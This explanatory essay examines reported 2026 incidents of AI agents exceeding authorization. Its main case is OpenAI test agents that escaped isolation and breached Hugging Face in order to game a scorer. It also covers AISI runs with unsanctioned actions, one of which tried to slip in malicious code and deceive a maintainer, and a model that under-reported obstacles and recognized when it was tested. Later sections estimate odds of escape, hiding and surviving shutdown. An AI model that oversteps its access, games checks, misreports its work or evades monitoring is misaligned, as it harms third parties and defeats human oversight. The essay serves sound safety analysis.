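An AI agent acts without authorization when it does something its operators never permitted, such as breaking into another company's computers. Some people fear that a future system could do this to gain power and, like a fraudster, could keep trying after thousands of failures because it needs to succeed only once. Others think it would be more like someone building a biological weapon, because a single failure that people notice could end the effort.

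### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. It had relaxed the usual safeguards but meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around both restrictions and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. By 19 July, agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

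Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Among agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% quickly joined it. OpenAI also found some agents that refused and called the attack unethical in their written reasoning.

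Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the way the instructions require. Agents had found the answers by a shortcut, but their reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject them. METR judges that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

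The intrusion was unauthorized, because the agents gained access that nobody had granted them, but it does not prove that they were seeking power. OpenAI reports that some agents began collecting access and passwords for the group's general use instead of for their own task. As far as METR could tell, however, the purpose of the intrusion was to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

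METR's judgement about motives is uncertain because it relied on other AI agents to read some 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, which people could not have read in six days. The reviewing agents made mistakes and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying.

The attack did not achieve its purpose. OpenAI's scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its answer, so the break-in improved no scores, but Hugging Face still had to deal with a serious intrusion. A fraudulent email does little harm if it fools nobody, whereas an agent with a mistaken plan can do a lot of harm even if the plan fails. An agent may therefore need less reliability to be dangerous than to achieve its goal.

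### How often agents exceed their limits

The intrusion is weak evidence of how often a single agent would misbehave, because the agents influenced one another. AISI's tests come closer to measuring a rate. In July, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

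| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm, but says several attempts failed only narrowly, because a person was alert.

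Mythos 5 acted without authorization in about a fifth of its runs, but the runs were not independent. Most of the unauthorized actions were part of one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The combined result for the other five models is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

The conditions also made overstepping more likely. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the agent could not solve the exercise without exceeding its limits, although agents sometimes overstepped even with correct instructions. OpenAI notes that the instructions named several systems as off limits but didn't specify which uses of the internet were allowed.

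AISI later tested OpenAI's models on a simulated internet with no access to real systems, again with the filters switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed an attack on software outside the scope of the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to state exactly what was in scope.

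AISI's main reservation is that a model may behave differently if it notices signs of a simulation. It might take more risks because no real person can get hurt, or fewer because someone is probably watching, so the measured rate could be too high or too low.

OpenAI says Astra stays within its authorized scope better than Sol does, and OpenAI's figures ranked the two models in the opposite order from AISI's. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both sets of results may be accurate, because a model can improve in one kind of situation and get worse in another. Six days after Astra's release, OpenAI added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

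### Rare events and many copies

Even a low rate of unauthorized actions produces many incidents if people run a model often enough. If a model acts without authorization once in 10,000 runs, a million runs should produce about 100 incidents. To expect fewer than one incident in a million runs, a company needs a rate below one in a million, and demonstrating that rate would take millions of test runs without an incident.

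OpenAI found that models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this kind of test can fall more than a hundredfold when they use ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Even so, a drop from 5% to 0.05% would still leave 500 incidents in a million runs of similar tasks. Few people give ChatGPT anything like a hacking exercise, so none of these rates predicts how often incidents happen in ordinary use.

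An incident is also just an attempt, which may fail. If each of 100 unauthorized attempts has an independent 2% chance of gaining the system something it can keep, and failures have no consequences, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds.

The agents can do better still if they share what they find. Suppose 10,000 agents each have an independent one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of their test environment. There is a 63% chance that at least one finds it, and if that agent can tell the others, all 10,000 can leave. Something similar happened in July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. One set up the main message channel, and another found a weakness at Hugging Face that hundreds then used. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that an agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

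However, a large group of agents is easier to notice. In early July, before the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were so active that they brought down the OpenAI service they were using to communicate.

### One failure can end every copy

An AI system may not be able to fail as freely as a fraudster can, mainly because arresting one fraudster leaves the others free to carry on, while a company that withdraws an AI model stops every copy it controls, including copies that have done nothing wrong.

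The earlier calculation of a human attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught also applies to an AI system that people could shut down after a failed attempt. In the example with 100 attempts, if each failure has a 10% chance of leading people to shut down every copy, the chance that the system succeeds before a shutdown falls from 87% to 17%. If each failure has a 50% chance of leading to a shutdown, it falls to 4%. To have an even chance of succeeding before a shutdown, the system would need to succeed in 9% of attempts in the first case and 33% in the second.

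But losing a single copy does little harm to the others. In July, some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own work, and several crashed or ended their runs while the others received the results. Such a crash harmed the group as little as an unanswered email harms a fraudster. An AI system could withstand any number of failures that look like ordinary software faults, as long as none leads people to withdraw the model.

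OpenAI could withdraw the research model by quarantining its weights, the numbers that make up the model, because it had the only copies that mattered. No company could do this with an open-weight model that thousands of people had downloaded, or with a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

Withdrawing a model does not change how a company trains the next one. OpenAI researchers told METR that, since at least May, the models involved had tended to set up unauthorized message channels. OpenAI thinks this began when agents it had trained to work together on some tasks started working together on others. If so, another model with similar training could behave the same way.

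### Keeping access is harder than gaining it

An AI system needs only one successful attempt to break into a computer, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Keeping control of the computer depends on pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, because the system has to avoid discovery every day. If people have a 1% chance each day of finding and removing the system, it has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. The daily chance of removal would have to be below about 1 in 3,500 for the system to have a 90% chance of lasting that long.

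An AI system acting without authorization could improve its odds of staying hidden by spreading out. With 100 separate hiding places, each with a 1% daily risk of discovery, there is a 92% chance that at least one stays undiscovered for a year. This assumes that the discoveries are independent. In practice, someone who found the first hiding place would look for the same signs elsewhere and might soon find the other 99.

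The agents that attacked Hugging Face lost their access on 13 July, two days after the attack began. Unauthorized activity at OpenAI went on for much longer. An agent left the first message for others on 12 May, ten weeks before OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July. OpenAI had not been monitoring agents' reasoning on these tests. It says that its current system for doing so would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

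An AI would also need a long series of successes to gain lasting power, such as getting into more systems, paying for computing and replacing whatever people took away. Until recently, most models could not complete even a long intrusion into one network. AISI's hardest simulation, Zero Energy, is a company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way through it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

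Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. A setup error also gave both models more initial access than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The number of steps in an intrusion therefore gives much less protection than it did in the spring of 2026, and more depends on whether people are watching and how fast they respond.

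### What OpenAI did after each warning

A failure serves as a warning only if someone recognizes it and acts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and also saw agents using the internet when they should not have been able to.

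The second clear warning came on 4 July, when the overloaded service failed. OpenAI's security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, and the company restarted its tests. The people leading the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

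OpenAI responded much more strongly once it understood what had happened. It called the incident a "warning shot" and quarantined the research model. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that in August the company paused part of its training and moved staff to safety work. OpenAI now monitors the reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

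These measures should make a failure more likely to stop an agent, but they did not prevent the next incident. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. It fixed the flaws, tightened internet restrictions and resumed training on 1 October.

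OpenAI has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In one known case, an agent accessed non-public files on the statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. In October, METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its safeguards, but the two groups have not verified this.

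Each pause followed an incident and led to repairs, which supports the view that failures warn people. The pauses give less support to the view that a single detected failure is final. A company that stops training loses time to its competitors, and OpenAI says its August measures came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI shut away one research model indefinitely, if not permanently, and resumed developing the others within weeks.

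### Models that failed and models that OpenAI released

Narayanan and Kapoor originally expected organizations to withdraw or redesign systems that failed early tests. Several models failed tests in 2026, with very different consequences.

| Model | Result | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research model | Carried out most of the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI quarantined it |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Took part in the attack | Stayed in public use |
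| GPT-6 Astra | Attacked out-of-scope software in 29.2% of simulated runs | OpenAI released it with safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Did not stay within its authorization well enough for OpenAI | OpenAI scrapped the release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests | OpenAI released it in November |

GPT-6.1 Astra fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation best. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in late September the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI found the problem before the public could use the model and cancelled a planned release because of it.

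OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. It was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested, so its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests. OpenAI may have fixed GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, but these results don't show that the replacement is more dependable than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had.

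In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that also reaches OpenAI's highest threshold for dangerous hacking ability. OpenAI says Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The company was evidently judging each model separately. That is reasonable if its tests can distinguish well-behaved models from badly behaved ones, but the conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra are a reason to doubt that the tests always can.

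OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra knowing about the failures. The model's system card described outside tests in which Astra had attempted the simulated attacks. OpenAI was relying on the model together with its filters and monitoring, which AISI had switched off for its tests. That can be a sound decision, just as a factory can safely use a dangerous machine behind a guard. But the controls must then be reliable too, and the damage in July came from tests in which OpenAI had left many of them off.

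Early failures can make a system worse if nobody notices them. OpenAI's review found that agents had increasingly cheated in elaborate ways during a training run that contributed to the research model. The training process rewarded results, so it reinforced the cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in July. Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary robot, sent to fetch paperclips as fast as possible, would be taken out of service the first time it tried to steal. But if its makers had checked only how quickly it came back, they would have trained it to steal more often.
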